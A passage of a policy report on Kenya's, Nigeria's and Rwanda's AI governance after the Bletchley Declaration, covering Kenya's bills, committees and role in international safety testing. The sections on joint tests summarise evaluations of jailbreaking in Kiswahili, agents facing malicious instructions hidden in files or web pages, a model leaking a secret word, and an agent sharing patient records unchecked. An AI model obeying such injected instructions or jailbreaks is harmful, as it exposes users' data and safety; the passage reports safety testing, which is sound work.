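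It is unclear how much of this money exists. The treasury may have approved it, or the figure may be an estimate of the whole strategy's cost, including what companies and donors would pay. In March 2025 the ministry complained of a lack of government-funded AI research and heavy reliance on foreign organisations. That is hard to reconcile with a billion dollars of public money arriving by August.

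No report mentions a share of the KSh 152 billion for the institute, so it doesn't get the second mark on that basis. But if the figure is roughly right, it is harder to argue that Kenya can't afford an institute. A share of 0.1 per cent would be about $1.2 million, which would probably pay a small Kenyan testing team for a few years.

CIPIT wrote in its summary of the plan that Kenya will "potentially" develop the institute, although the ministry had used no such qualifier. People from CIPIT had worked on the strategy, one as its legal expert and another in its working group. If they saw the institute as optional, ministry officials probably did too.

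The ministry could move quickly on projects it cared about. CIPIT describes a scheme to teach AI skills to 100,000 public servants, which the government announced soon after the strategy. By August 2025 the scheme had an implementation board, co-chaired by the ministry's top civil servant for ICT, and the government planned to share the training model with 37 other African countries. Training is an easier project than a safety institute and has more obvious beneficiaries. But the comparison suggests that the institute was held up in 2025 at least partly by a lack of interest, and not only by Kenya's limited administrative capacity.

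### A bill for an AI commissioner

A Senate bill is the closest Kenya has come to legally requiring anyone to test AI. It followed several earlier efforts. A 2023 bill from the Robotics Society of Kenya found little support. In June 2025 Marianne Kitany, a member of the National Assembly, moved a motion for a comprehensive AI framework, citing disinformation, privacy violations, biased algorithms and job losses. On 6 February 2026 the High Court issued an order on an urgent petition. The news site iAfrica reported that the petitioners argued Kenya's lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened fundamental rights such as privacy and equality.

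The petition is the kind of domestic pressure that Simmons expects from ratified treaties. The petitioners based their argument on rights, which a Kenyan court can enforce, unlike the Bletchley text.

Thirteen days after the order, the Senate published the Artificial Intelligence Bill. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) names Senator Karen Nyamu as the sponsor and dates the first reading to 2 April. The bill aimed to make the use of AI ethical, transparent and accountable, encourage innovation, and set up an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner.

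According to a commentary by CIPIT, the bill would sort AI systems by how badly they could harm people's health, safety and rights, the environment or society. Systems with "unacceptable" risk would be illegal. Anyone deploying a high-risk system would first have to assess its risks and its effects on human rights, and make sure people could trace and explain its decisions. Companies could test new products in a "regulatory sandbox", a controlled setting with a regulator watching. The most serious offences would carry a fine of up to KSh 5 million (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both.

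These duties would fall mainly on the companies and public bodies that use AI, which would assess their own systems. But the Commissioner's office would also conduct audits and risk assessments and monitor systems already on the market. The President would appoint the Commissioner with Parliament's approval, and allAfrica's *Kenya* lists powers to inspect AI systems, summon people and obtain records. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws worldwide, classifies the bill under testing requirements.

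If Parliament had passed the bill, the office would have met the first of the four marks, a formal mandate. It might have had little to do with frontier AI, but that wouldn't affect whether it met the marks. The bill covered systems used in Kenya, whoever built them, so a bank's lending software would have been a more typical case than a new model from OpenAI.

Afriwise's *Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* describes the bill as partly modelled on the EU AI Act, and Vellum's *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* notes that the bill refers to that act. According to the accounting firm EY (2026), the sponsor's stated reasons for the bill were gaps in existing Kenyan law and the need for a dedicated body to manage AI risks. CIPIT's commentary covers the bill's background at some length without mentioning Bletchley. The declaration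 Kenya signed there leaned towards the British approach of safety institutes and voluntary testing, but the bill's sponsor drew on EU law to write binding rules. The bill is therefore poor evidence that signing the declaration led to anything.

Lawyers disagreed about how good the bill was. It defines a high-risk system as one that poses significant risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or the welfare of society, "as prescribed by regulations". The law firm Oraro thought this clearly identified the systems. CIPIT objected that the bill set no criteria for the risk classes and took no account of how Kenyans already use AI. CIPIT has the better argument, since a company couldn't tell from the definition whether its system was high-risk until someone wrote the regulations. CIPIT also reported doubts about whether Kenya needed a new office when the data protection office might do the work,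 and it criticised the timing because the government had not finished its national AI policy.

In October 2026 the Senate's committee on information and communication technology rejected the bill. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that members thought heavy fines, possible prison terms and constant compliance work would drive local developers out of a young market. Most Kenyan AI companies are small start-ups that adapt open-source tools for farming, health care, lending or schools, and they have no legal departments. A fine of KSh 5 million could close such a company but would barely affect a large American firm. According to Ngugi, the bill partly addressed this by allowing fines based on a percentage of turnover.

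By December the emphasis had shifted to whether a policy or a law should come first. On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and that any AI law wait for a national policy. This was close to the government's own plan. In the 2025 strategy, the ministry wanted a policy and "soft" rules first, and an AI act only "as AI matures in Kenya".

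The bill isn't formally dead, because a committee recommendation is not a vote of the Senate. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, from the parliamentary monitoring group Mzalendo, listed the bill at its second reading, with no recorded vote. But its prospects are poor, because it is a senator's bill and the responsible committee wants to shelve it.

The committee disliked the bill's punishments, paperwork and timing. None of the reported objections was about public testing of AI systems. Nobody appears to have proposed a short law that would give one office the power and money to test AI products without creating new crimes. Such a law would avoid most of these complaints and do more for Kenya's score on the four marks than the whole of Nyamu's bill.

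### The cabinet committee and the draft policy

While the bill was waiting, the cabinet, chaired by President William Ruto, established a Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 30 June 2026. According to CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, the committee's job is to steer the strategy, coordinate policy across ministries and make Kenya a regional leader in responsible AI. It is also meant to promote innovation, jobs and better public services, and to put "appropriate governance frameworks and safeguards" in place.

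Unlike the strategy, this is a cabinet decision. It doesn't meet the first mark, though, because the committee's mandate is to coordinate, and its ministers won't test models. It matters to the institute indirectly. CIPIT expects the committee to settle disputes between ministries over responsibilities and resources, and to decide which flagship projects come first. If anyone in Kenya can move project 5.2.3 beyond its single line in the strategy, it is probably this committee.

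The next place to look for the institute is the Draft Kenya AI and other Emerging Technologies Policy, which the 2025 strategy had called for and the government published in 2026. CIPIT describes the bodies it would create or involve:

- a national steering committee,
- a council established by statute,
- a secretariat inside the ICT ministry,
- technical working groups,
- regulators, ministries and county governments, which would carry out the policy in their own areas.

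CIPIT's description of the draft policy does not mention a safety institute. Because the description is a summary, the draft could still include one, perhaps as a task for a later year. But the summary focuses on the policy's institutional design, so it would be odd to leave out a new national institute. Most likely the drafters either dropped the idea or gave it so little weight that a careful reader passed over it.

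A technical working group that did the testing seems unlikely to meet the criteria, because working groups usually consist of people who have other jobs and meet occasionally. A unit of full-time engineers inside the secretariat might meet them, if the ministry hired the engineers.

The council would need a law, but the Senate committee wants AI laws to wait for the policy, which is still a draft more than a year after work on it began in November 2025. A separate draft data governance policy from May 2026 also warns against standalone laws that don't fit under a common framework. Each position is sensible, but together they mean Kenya needs at least a final policy and then a law before it can have a statutory AI body, and the government has announced no date for either.

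Since March 2025 Kenya has had a strategy, two draft policies, a bill and a committee to coordinate them, which fits Meyer and colleagues' expectation that failed plans lead to more planning. A more charitable reading is that countries normally need a policy and a coordinating body before they can fund anything sensibly. *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in July the government was building its policy on a dedicated bill and tougher cybercrime law, so officials did have concrete rules in mind. However, those rules were about threats from people who misuse technology, and a government can pass them without employing anyone who can test a model.

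### Two announcements in September 2026

Kenya's most visible work on AI safety in 2026 was diplomatic. In mid-September, Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported remarks by Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology. Thigo said that talks on AI safety had gained momentum since Ruto and French President Emmanuel Macron held a session on the subject at the France-Africa summit in Nairobi.

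About a week later, Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) describes it as a framework for cooperation on responsible AI, research and applications. The signing came days after Anthropic named Kenya in a report on threats.

Either announcement could become useful. A developer like Anthropic can give a testing team the model access and expert help it needs, but Kenya would first need such a team. An African initiative could spread the cost of testing across several countries, if someone hired the testers.

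The 2025 strategy helps explain why the diplomatic work is ahead. The ministry planned an "AI and emerging tech diplomacy program" as another flagship project, measured by the number of worthwhile partnerships with AI organisations abroad. A declaration with Anthropic adds one to that number. Opening the safety institute would not raise any indicator in the governance chapter unless it also produced standards or partnerships. The indicators are unlikely to be the only cause, since presidents everywhere like summits, but they do show what the ministry had decided to count as success.

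### What exists in December 2026

Scored on the four marks, the bodies that might have become Kenya's testing institution come out as follows.

| Body | Position in December 2026 | Mandate to test AI | Own budget | Technical staff | Published evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI risk and safety institute | One line in the 2025 strategy | No | None reported | None reported | None reported |
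| Office of the AI Commissioner | Proposed in a bill that a Senate committee wants to shelve | Only if the bill becomes law | No | No | No |
| Standing Cabinet Committee on AI | Established on 30 June 2026 | No, it coordinates policy | None reported | No | No |
| Council and secretariat in the draft policy | Proposed | None reported | None reported | None reported | No |

The lack of reports does not prove that Kenya has no safety unit. The evidence consists of news stories, parliamentary documents and legal commentary. It does not include the ICT ministry's budget estimates, staff lists or job advertisements, where a small unit would show up first. A team of three engineers at the ministry with a modest grant could have gone unnoticed.

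A proper institute could hardly have opened unnoticed. Kenya's government wants to be seen as Africa's leader in AI and publicises its declarations, committees and training schemes, so it would have announced a new safety institute too. Kenyan lawyers would also have mentioned it. When CIPIT discussed whether the AI Commissioner would duplicate an existing body, it named the data protection office, although an operating safety institute would have been a more obvious overlap. CIPIT's account of the cabinet committee, written in mid-2026 to explain how Kenya's AI institutions fit together, doesn't mention a safety institute either.

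The silence is therefore strong evidence against a publicly launched institute but weak evidence against an unannounced small team or budget line. The case is strongest against published evaluations, because a search should find them. Apart from the joint tests Kenya took part in through the Network, there is no sign that the Kenyan government has evaluated any AI model.

Kenya does show one early sign of progress that would support the hopeful answer, since Thigo's work as an official includes AI safety. The institute itself has, if anything, lost ground. A national strategy named it as a project in March 2025, but a year later the main published account of the policy meant to carry out that strategy did not mention it. Even a small allocation for the institute in the ministry's next budget would reverse that impression.

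## Kenya's seat in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes

Kenya was one of ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The others were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Kenya was the only African member and had no safety institute at the time. Its ministry first listed such an institute as a project four months later.

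### How Kenya got in

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, announced the Network at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The obvious members were the ten countries and the EU that had just agreed to the Seoul Statement of Intent, and Kenya wasn't among them. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Germany and Italy were potential members because they had agreed to the statement, but in September Raimondo and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, confirmed Kenya as the final member. CSIS gives no reason for the choice. Kenya may not have replaced either country, since both could take part through the EU.

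No public document names the government that proposed Kenya. It was most likely the United States, which announced the members, hosted the meeting and became the Network's first chair. The timing also points to the United States, since President Ruto was in Washington on a state visit in the week of the Seoul summit. On 23 May the two governments agreed to set up a Strategic Dialogue on safe and secure AI, as Digital Policy Alert records. DW's *Biden says Kenya in line to be 1st sub-Saharan non-NATO ally* covers a larger gain for Kenya from the same visit. A seat in a new US-led network would have fitted well with both the dialogue and the planned ally status.

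If that guess is right, Kenya owed its seat more to good relations with the United States than to the Bletchley Declaration. Nigeria and Rwanda also endorsed the declaration but did not get seats.

The network's entry rule was loose from the start and became looser. In May the U.S. Department of Commerce invited safety institutes and "other government-backed scientific offices focused on AI safety". The September announcement, NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024), kept the word "scientific". The mission statement that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) adopted in San Francisco described the members as safety institutes and "government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation". The members also called themselves "technical organisations", a term that fits Kenya's delegation only loosely, since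 its leader, technology envoy Philip Thigo, is a diplomat. Kenya was not the only exception, as CSIS noted that Australia hadn't clearly said whether it would set up an institute either.

The state broadcaster, KBC, quoted Thigo in *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* as writing that Kenya was "a founding member of this global initiative". The government's news agency ran a similar story by Mabonga, *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Both stories stress that Kenya was the only African country at the launch, but neither mentions a Kenyan testing team or a plan for one.

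### What members give and get

In the mission statement, the members planned to work on research, testing, shared guidance and "inclusion". Inclusion meant sharing information and technical tools with countries at all levels of development, so that more of them could take part in safety science. The statement qualifies most of these plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

The statement sets no fee, minimum staff or voting rules. CSIS described the default as deciding by consensus or letting members opt in to particular projects. Kenya therefore had an equal say, though there were very few decisions to vote on.

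Membership reliably gave a country a place at the network's meetings and in its joint tests, but members did not promise one another money, computing power or access to companies' unreleased models. When the network launched, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (AI-generated images, audio and text). USAID, the U.S. aid agency, set aside another $3.8 million for building capacity in its partner countries, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). Kenya might have been eligible for the USAID money, but no report shows that it received any, and the Trump administration dismantled the agency in 2025.

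### The pilot test

The Network has published three joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of who did what in each. The US, the UK and Singapore led the first before the San Francisco meeting, as a "proof-of-concept" for testing across borders, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). They tested one open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on three existing benchmarks. For one benchmark, the American institute asked the model exam-style questions in 14 languages, and it did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

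Other members gave "input" to the pilot, but the published report does not name them or record whether Kenyans helped interpret the Swahili scores.

### The multilingual test

The second exercise did cover Kiswahili, and a Kenyan team did the Kiswahili work. Singapore led the language tests with Japan. A first account came out on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, including a version from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The full report is by Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The test had four steps:

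1. Members translated up to 699 English prompts into each of nine other languages, more than 6,000 in total. The prompts dealt with privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", or tricking a model out of its safety rules.
2. Singapore's institute put the prompts to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, using Moonshot, its own testing software.
3. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.
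4. People who knew each language judged the answers too, and their verdict counted when they disagreed with the model.

Across the ten languages, people found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The published results don't identify the models. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaking, and Kiswahili was among the worst languages for it, with only about half the answers acceptable for at least one of the models. In some categories the two models' Kiswahili scores differed by up to 31 percentage points, so how well a Kenyan using Kiswahili was protected depended heavily on the model.

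Kenya's four contributors, Angela Kinuthia, Jean Wangari, Michael Michie and Stephanie Kasaon, judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote the chapter on the language. They found that the models often mixed Kiswahili with English, or answered entirely in English. Sometimes a model repeated the question or answered a different one. Some answers gave part of the instructions for an illegal act before pointing out that it was illegal, and in one case a model revealed a secret word while refusing to reveal it. The judge model also made mistakes that a Kiswahili speaker would not, such as failing to recognise an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi..." ("Sorry, I can't...") as a refusal.

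These are useful observations that a team in London could not easily have made. But the chapter has no figures, whereas the Japanese team published detailed counts of where people and the judge model disagreed, and also ran its own tests.

### The test of AI agents

Kenya did more in the third exercise, in July 2025. The exercise tested AI agents, which are models that can use software tools, for example to send emails or move money. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two strands, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one led by the UK on cybersecurity.

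For the first strand, Singapore gave two unnamed models, a large closed one and a smaller open one, 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tools were simulated, so the agents moved no real money or data. An agent passed if it refused a harmful request, ignored a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, or did a harmless task safely.

Most of the tasks came from existing public test sets, but the Kenyan team wrote ten new ones on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and the tools to go with them. These made up roughly an eighth of the fraud tasks. They cover harms that Kenyans worry about, and agents were tested on them in nine languages. This is the best example so far of the Network reflecting a Global South member's priorities.

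In Kiswahili the agents passed 35 per cent of the time, against about 40 per cent in English, but with so few tasks and only one run of each, that gap is weak evidence of a real difference. The gap between the models is harder to dismiss, since the larger one passed 51 per cent of the Kiswahili tasks and the smaller one 20 per cent. The larger model passed all 13 fraud tasks with a hidden malicious instruction, and the smaller one passed none. Even the larger one agreed to share patients' records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them.

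The Kenyan team also found the two judge models unreliable: their verdicts differed from those of human annotators in about 40 per cent of the Kiswahili cases. In the multilingual exercise, the difference had been at most 5 per cent of the Kiswahili answers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because agents' behaviour is harder to judge than a chatbot's answers. But while automated judges are this poor in Kiswahili, any serious test in the language will need people who speak it.

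### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues reviewed the reports on all three exercises and recorded what each member did. Singapore and the UK led parts of all three, and the US and Japan each led part of one. The table groups the members by how often they ran models.

| Exercises in which they ran models | Members | Exercises in which they led or designed something new |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Singapore and the UK | All three for both |
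| Two | Australia | Two |
| One | The US, Japan, France, South Korea and the EU | Two for France, none for the EU, one for each of the others |
| None recorded | Canada and Kenya | One for Kenya, none for Canada |

Only Canada and Kenya have no recorded runs. Singapore even ran the ten tasks that the Kenyan team wrote, using its own platform and scoring rules. Adan and colleagues classify Kenya's part as "extractive collaboration", in which outsiders control the computing and most of the design while African participants supply labour, data or limited design work.

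That label seems too harsh. Canada's part would fit the same description, and hardly anyone would say that Singapore was exploiting Canada. Adan and colleagues accept that the documents can't show whether either country chose its role, and that an unrecorded run may have happened. They are right about the more modest point that outsiders have no good reason to think a team could run a test alone if it has never been seen to run one.

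A lack of hardware is probably not the whole explanation. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that put 100 harmful requests to a small open model in English, Swahili and four other languages. It took about two hours on a single consumer computer. On the 75 requests reported, the model gave no unsafe answers in English and eight in Swahili. The test was cruder than the Network's, because the model was far smaller and software did the translating and judging. Still, a Kenyan team could have done something similar with a good laptop. It wouldn't have needed new prompts, because Singapore released the ones from the multilingual exercise for anyone to use.

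It is also unclear what the Kenyan team was. Both full reports credit its chapters to "Kenya AISI", which implies that Kenya had an institute. Adan and colleagues also say this body had a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but they cite no law, budget or appointment. Between the two exercises, the ministry's strategy still listed the institute only as a plan. "Kenya AISI" was most likely a convenient name for the people Kenya had put forward.

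However, the same four people are named in both reports. The lists of contributors don't give their employers, so they could be civil servants, consultants or volunteers. These four, who worked on both exercises, are the closest thing Kenya has to the third mark, technical staff.

### After the change of name

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and adopted the Network's current name, which replaced "safety institutes" with "measurement, evaluation and science". The UK became the Network's coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government presented the name change as a sharper focus on the science of measurement. The new name fits Kenya better because it no longer implies that each member has an institute.

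The Network also moved from joint tests to guidance. In February 2026 it published a list of points on which members agreed, including that evaluators should state their aims and report their methods so that others can repeat the work. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members also agreed that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. The Kiswahili results support this point, although the UK's summary doesn't credit any one country with it.

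NIST published the American account of the same list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The US aims in the Network given there include promoting innovation, reflecting "American values" and countering "authoritarian influence", but not building capacity in poorer countries.

The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed their first best-practice document. It is for outside evaluators and covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full capabilities, and keeping proper logs. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also lists three essays by members: Singapore on testing whole AI systems, Canada on what evaluators should disclose, and France on what to prioritise when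 resources are limited. None of the three came from Kenya, which might have had more to say than France about working with limited resources.

The UK's account does not identify any Kenyan contribution. Kenyans may have helped draft the guidance that the members issued jointly, but only the two test reports include Kenyan names. Adan and colleagues found no further joint test by October 2026. Kenya was still listed as a member in July 2026, a year after its last documented technical contribution.

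### Full members and associates

Just before the San Francisco meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed dividing the Network into three tiers. It noted that the Network had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. Countries with an established institute or an equivalent body would be core members, with votes, the right to lead working groups and access to everything members shared. Countries whose efforts were "nascent" would be associates, who could join working groups and see some of the shared material but not vote. Kenya would almost certainly have been in this second tier. Companies, universities and others could be observers.

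Such a plan has decent reasons behind it. Some evaluations involve secrets about cyberattacks or weapons, which governments share only with partners whose security they trust. A small group of capable institutes can also agree on technical methods faster than a large mixed one, and a lower tier would admit countries that now have no place. CSIS similarly argued that members' influence should in the long run be proportionate to what they contribute, and that new members should first show a minimum of expertise.

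The argument for giving Kenya an equal seat is that countries like it notice things other members miss. CSIS also made this point, and the ten fraud tasks support it. Demotion would also have been awkward for Thigo, who would have had to present a second-class membership at home, and it might have weakened any interest the government had in building an institute. But a government that already has full membership without an institute has less reason to build one.

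The joint tests were already tiered. Singapore and the UK led and ran them, most other members ran some of the testing, and Kenya and Canada contributed. Kenya's equal seat did not change this, and a vote would not have either. The more valuable part of the 2024 plan for Kenya was a joint fund to help members who lacked resources take part in working groups. Kenya would have benefited more from associate membership with a grant and some computing time than from full membership without them.

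Sumaya Nur Adan, the lead author of that plan, also led the 2026 study of the joint tests, which makes more demanding recommendations. She and her colleagues propose that every participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one strand of the test, and be free to publish separately. This would probably make the tests slower and a bit messier, but it would also give each member experience in running an evaluation, which is what Kenya most obviously lacks.

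### Status or capacity

The seat gave Kenya status as the network's only African member since 2024, which state media emphasised. It probably also gave four people some skills, since they went from judging other people's tests in February 2025 to writing their own tasks and tools by July. This slightly supports the view that signing, or at least joining the network, was a start.

Kenya's seat in the network has not visibly produced a domestic institution. No published test shows the Kenyan team working without Singapore or the UK, and the planned institute made no visible progress while Kenya held the seat. The government may have treated membership as a substitute for an institute, but it is just as possible that the two were unrelated.

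Better records could settle much of this. The ministry could disclose who employs the four contributors, on what budget, and whether they still do the work. Singapore could disclose whether it offered Kenya the chance to run models, and how Kenya responded. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants, which may reveal some of this. The most convincing evidence would be a new test in which the Kenyan team ran its own ten fraud tasks on a chatbot that is popular in Kenya today, scored the results by its own rules, and published them. That would show that the skills had outlasted the joint exercises, and it would be Kenya's first evaluation of its own.

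## Nigeria and Rwanda after Bletchley

Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African governments besides Kenya to endorse the Bletchley Declaration, as Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with ‘The Bletchley Declaration’* reported. Neither joined the Network, but both had done more on AI domestically than Kenya by November 2023. Nigeria already had a national AI centre, and Rwanda had a national AI policy. Because the centre and the policy predate the declaration, the relevant evidence is what each government added or changed afterwards.

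Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's minister of communications and digital economy, and Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's ICT minister, went to Bletchley. Press coverage of the signing includes little from either of them. Nairametrics' *Nigeria, 27 other countries sign ‘Bletchley Declaration’ on AI safety* quoted the British prime minister and spokespeople for France and South Korea, but not Tijani. No public remark by Ingabire on the declaration has turned up. They may well have said something that day, but there is no known promise from either about domestic institutions.

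### A centre that builds AI

*Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026) dates the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR) to November 2020, three years before the Bletchley summit, and describes it as the government's designated body for AI research, capacity building and governance. NCAIR is part of the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), which carries out the ministry's technology policy.

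The centre's remit may have widened since the summit. The Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (draft, August 2024) introduces NCAIR as a research facility for AI, robotics, drones and connected devices that also supports start-ups and job creation, with no mention of governance in that description. The apparent change could easily be a matter of wording, and no source records a law or decree that gave the centre new duties.

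NCAIR's recent work mostly promotes the use of AI. allAfrica's *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (2026) lists NCAIR and Meta among the partners behind GovGuide Nigeria, a voice and text assistant that helps people find government services in English, Hausa, Igbo and other languages. The government released GovGuide in May 2026. An obvious first Nigerian evaluation would test whether it gives people wrong advice in Hausa, and NCAIR could presumably run that test because it helped build the assistant. There is no sign that NCAIR has published one.

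### One sentence on Bletchley

The idea of a national AI strategy in Nigeria also predates the summit. The ministry had included it in its strategic plan, which the reference list of NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) dates to October 2023. Experts worked on the strategy at a four-day workshop in April 2024, and the ministry released its draft that August. Tijani announced the launch in April 2025, together with a network of practitioners meant to keep "ethics and safety" central, according to Nairametrics' *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity* (2025). The final text came out in September 2025 and covers the years to 2029.

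Unlike their Kenyan counterparts, the Nigerian officials mentioned that their country had signed the declaration. They gave it one sentence in the draft's introduction, as a commitment to "AI development that mitigates risk" and as an example of Nigeria's work abroad. The next sentence is about a US-led coalition on secure AI that Nigeria had also joined. For how a government can put ethics into practice, the officials relied on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and its method for assessing a country's readiness. Buza and Taha found that the final strategy also cites Bletchley, next to the UNESCO text and the American AI Risk Management Framework, but the declaration seems to have served mainly as a credential.

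The draft does have provisions on safety and ethics. The ministry wanted

- an expert group to give independent advice on AI ethics,
- a standard tool for checking AI projects against ethical principles,
- a regulator to give guidance and enforce ethical standards,
- a framework for managing the risks of AI systems in use.

The final version keeps the expert group, the regulator and the risk framework, according to an OECD database entry, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026). On paper this satisfies the loose Bletchley agenda, but none of it clearly requires anyone to test how a model behaves. The tool for checking projects against principles comes closest, but it could just be a questionnaire. In August 2026 the government was still only planning to set up the expert group.

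The final strategy's list of contributors has 151 entries, including people from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Huawei, many Nigerian academics, and one person from a policy centre in Rwanda. Nobody on it represents a foreign AI safety institute. The list is only a small clue to where the ideas came from, but if signing had led to contact with the British institute, the strategy would have been a natural place for that institute to contribute.

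### Bills that the public can't read

Three bills before Nigeria's National Assembly deal with AI in general. One, from October 2024, merges four proposals and would create a National AI Regulatory Authority. A Senate bill from February 2025 would create a National AI Commission, and a third, from October 2025, would regulate how people develop and use AI. Buza and Taha note that the full texts are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether any would require testing.

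A fourth bill, on the digital economy and online government, may be closer to passing. In July 2026 Senator Shuaib Salisu, who chairs the Senate's ICT committee, said it was in its third reading and would become law within weeks (THISDAY, *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks*, 2026). The bill would sort AI systems into four or five categories with different requirements for deployment. But Buza and Taha, whose information also runs to July 2026, record only a first reading in each chamber, in July 2024. Salisu should know where the bill stands, but he was speaking at an AI conference and had some reason to be optimistic.

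Nigeria's existing regulators have gone further than the strategy. A data protection directive that took effect in September 2025 tells organisations that use AI on personal data to test their tools in a low-risk setting first, monitor them afterwards, and stop using them if they can't reduce the risks enough. The central bank's June 2025 standards for anti-money-laundering software require a yearly independent check of AI models for accuracy, fairness and bias. Banks have until March 2028 to install such software. Public bodies also need NITDA's approval to buy AI-enabled systems worth ₦10 million or more.

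These rules are the best Nigerian evidence for the view that safety institutes are the wrong measure. They rest on a data protection act from June 2023, before Bletchley, and on the ordinary powers of a bank regulator. They also deal with harms that Nigerians already face. Their weakness is that companies test their own systems or arrange for someone else to test them, and the public may never see the results.

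In allAfrica's *Nigeria's AI Ambitions Vs. the Regulatory Void* (2026), Adetokunbo Abiola writes that the legal right to object to automated decisions is close to useless in practice, and that no rule requires banks to audit their models against local fraud patterns before use. Abiola gives the example of Angela Olusola, a trader who couldn't buy food after a fraud-detection system froze her account for two or three days. Abiola also cites research that linked 186 preventable deaths to errors by AI diagnostic tools marketed as "wellness" apps rather than as registered medical devices.

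Abiola's claim about audits is a little too strong, given the data protection directive, but the examples suggest that a rule requiring companies to test does not make them do it. The closest thing to a Nigerian enforcement case is a November 2025 guide from the data protection commission, which documents impact assessments of nine young AI companies. These assessments are useful, but they examine how a company plans to handle people's data and what might go wrong, not how its system behaves.

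### Nigerian money goes to adoption

A 2025 study by Mo Shehu and Gideon Onunwa found that Nigeria lacked a dedicated AI budget, an enforceable AI law and a way to monitor progress, according to Tech Economy. Some funding has followed. NCAIR's *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story Ecosystem Compilation* (2026) lists a $7.5 million fund and a smaller one for start-ups among the results of the strategy's first two years. The larger fund is meant to increase public institutions' use of AI, according to *Nigeria inaugurates AI scaling hub, unveils $7.5m fund for public sector innovation* (Oluokun, 2026). None of these reports mentions money for testing the AI systems those institutions adopt.

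NCAIR's list also includes AI Safety Nigeria, a group that teaches people about AI safety and helped produce Buza and Taha's study. The hopeful answer depends on groups like this campaigning for safety institutions. So far it appears to have focused on education and research, and there is no record of it using the Bletchley text to press the ministry for a testing body.

The government's most ambitious new body is the National AI Trust. Ten AI experts and two ministers are to raise money, provide oversight and guide AI development, according to another OECD entry, *National Artificial Intelligence Trust* (2025). Buza and Taha say the government established the trust in February 2025, but Tijani unveiled its "vision" at a workshop in London sixteen months later, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Artificial Intelligence Trust* now lists it as under deliberation. Its purpose includes the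 safe development and deployment of AI, according to Tech and Biz. It could eventually fund a testing team, but for now it looks more like another example of the repeated planning that Meyer and colleagues described.

None of this has hurt Nigeria's reputation. In July 2026 it ranked first in Africa and 38th of 135 countries in the Global Index on Responsible AI, up 42 places, with a score of 45.93 out of 100. allAfrica (2026) reported that Tijani credited the government's deliberate efforts. The index covers frameworks, institutions and safeguards, so a country can evidently rise many places without publishing any tests of AI models.

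### Rwanda's policy came first

Rwanda's cabinet approved its National AI Policy on 20 April 2023, more than six months before Bletchley, according to Access Partnership's *Rwandan government approves National AI Policy*. The ICT ministry and the Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority (RURA) wrote the policy with help from the German development agency GIZ, the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in Kigali, and the non-profit The Future Society.

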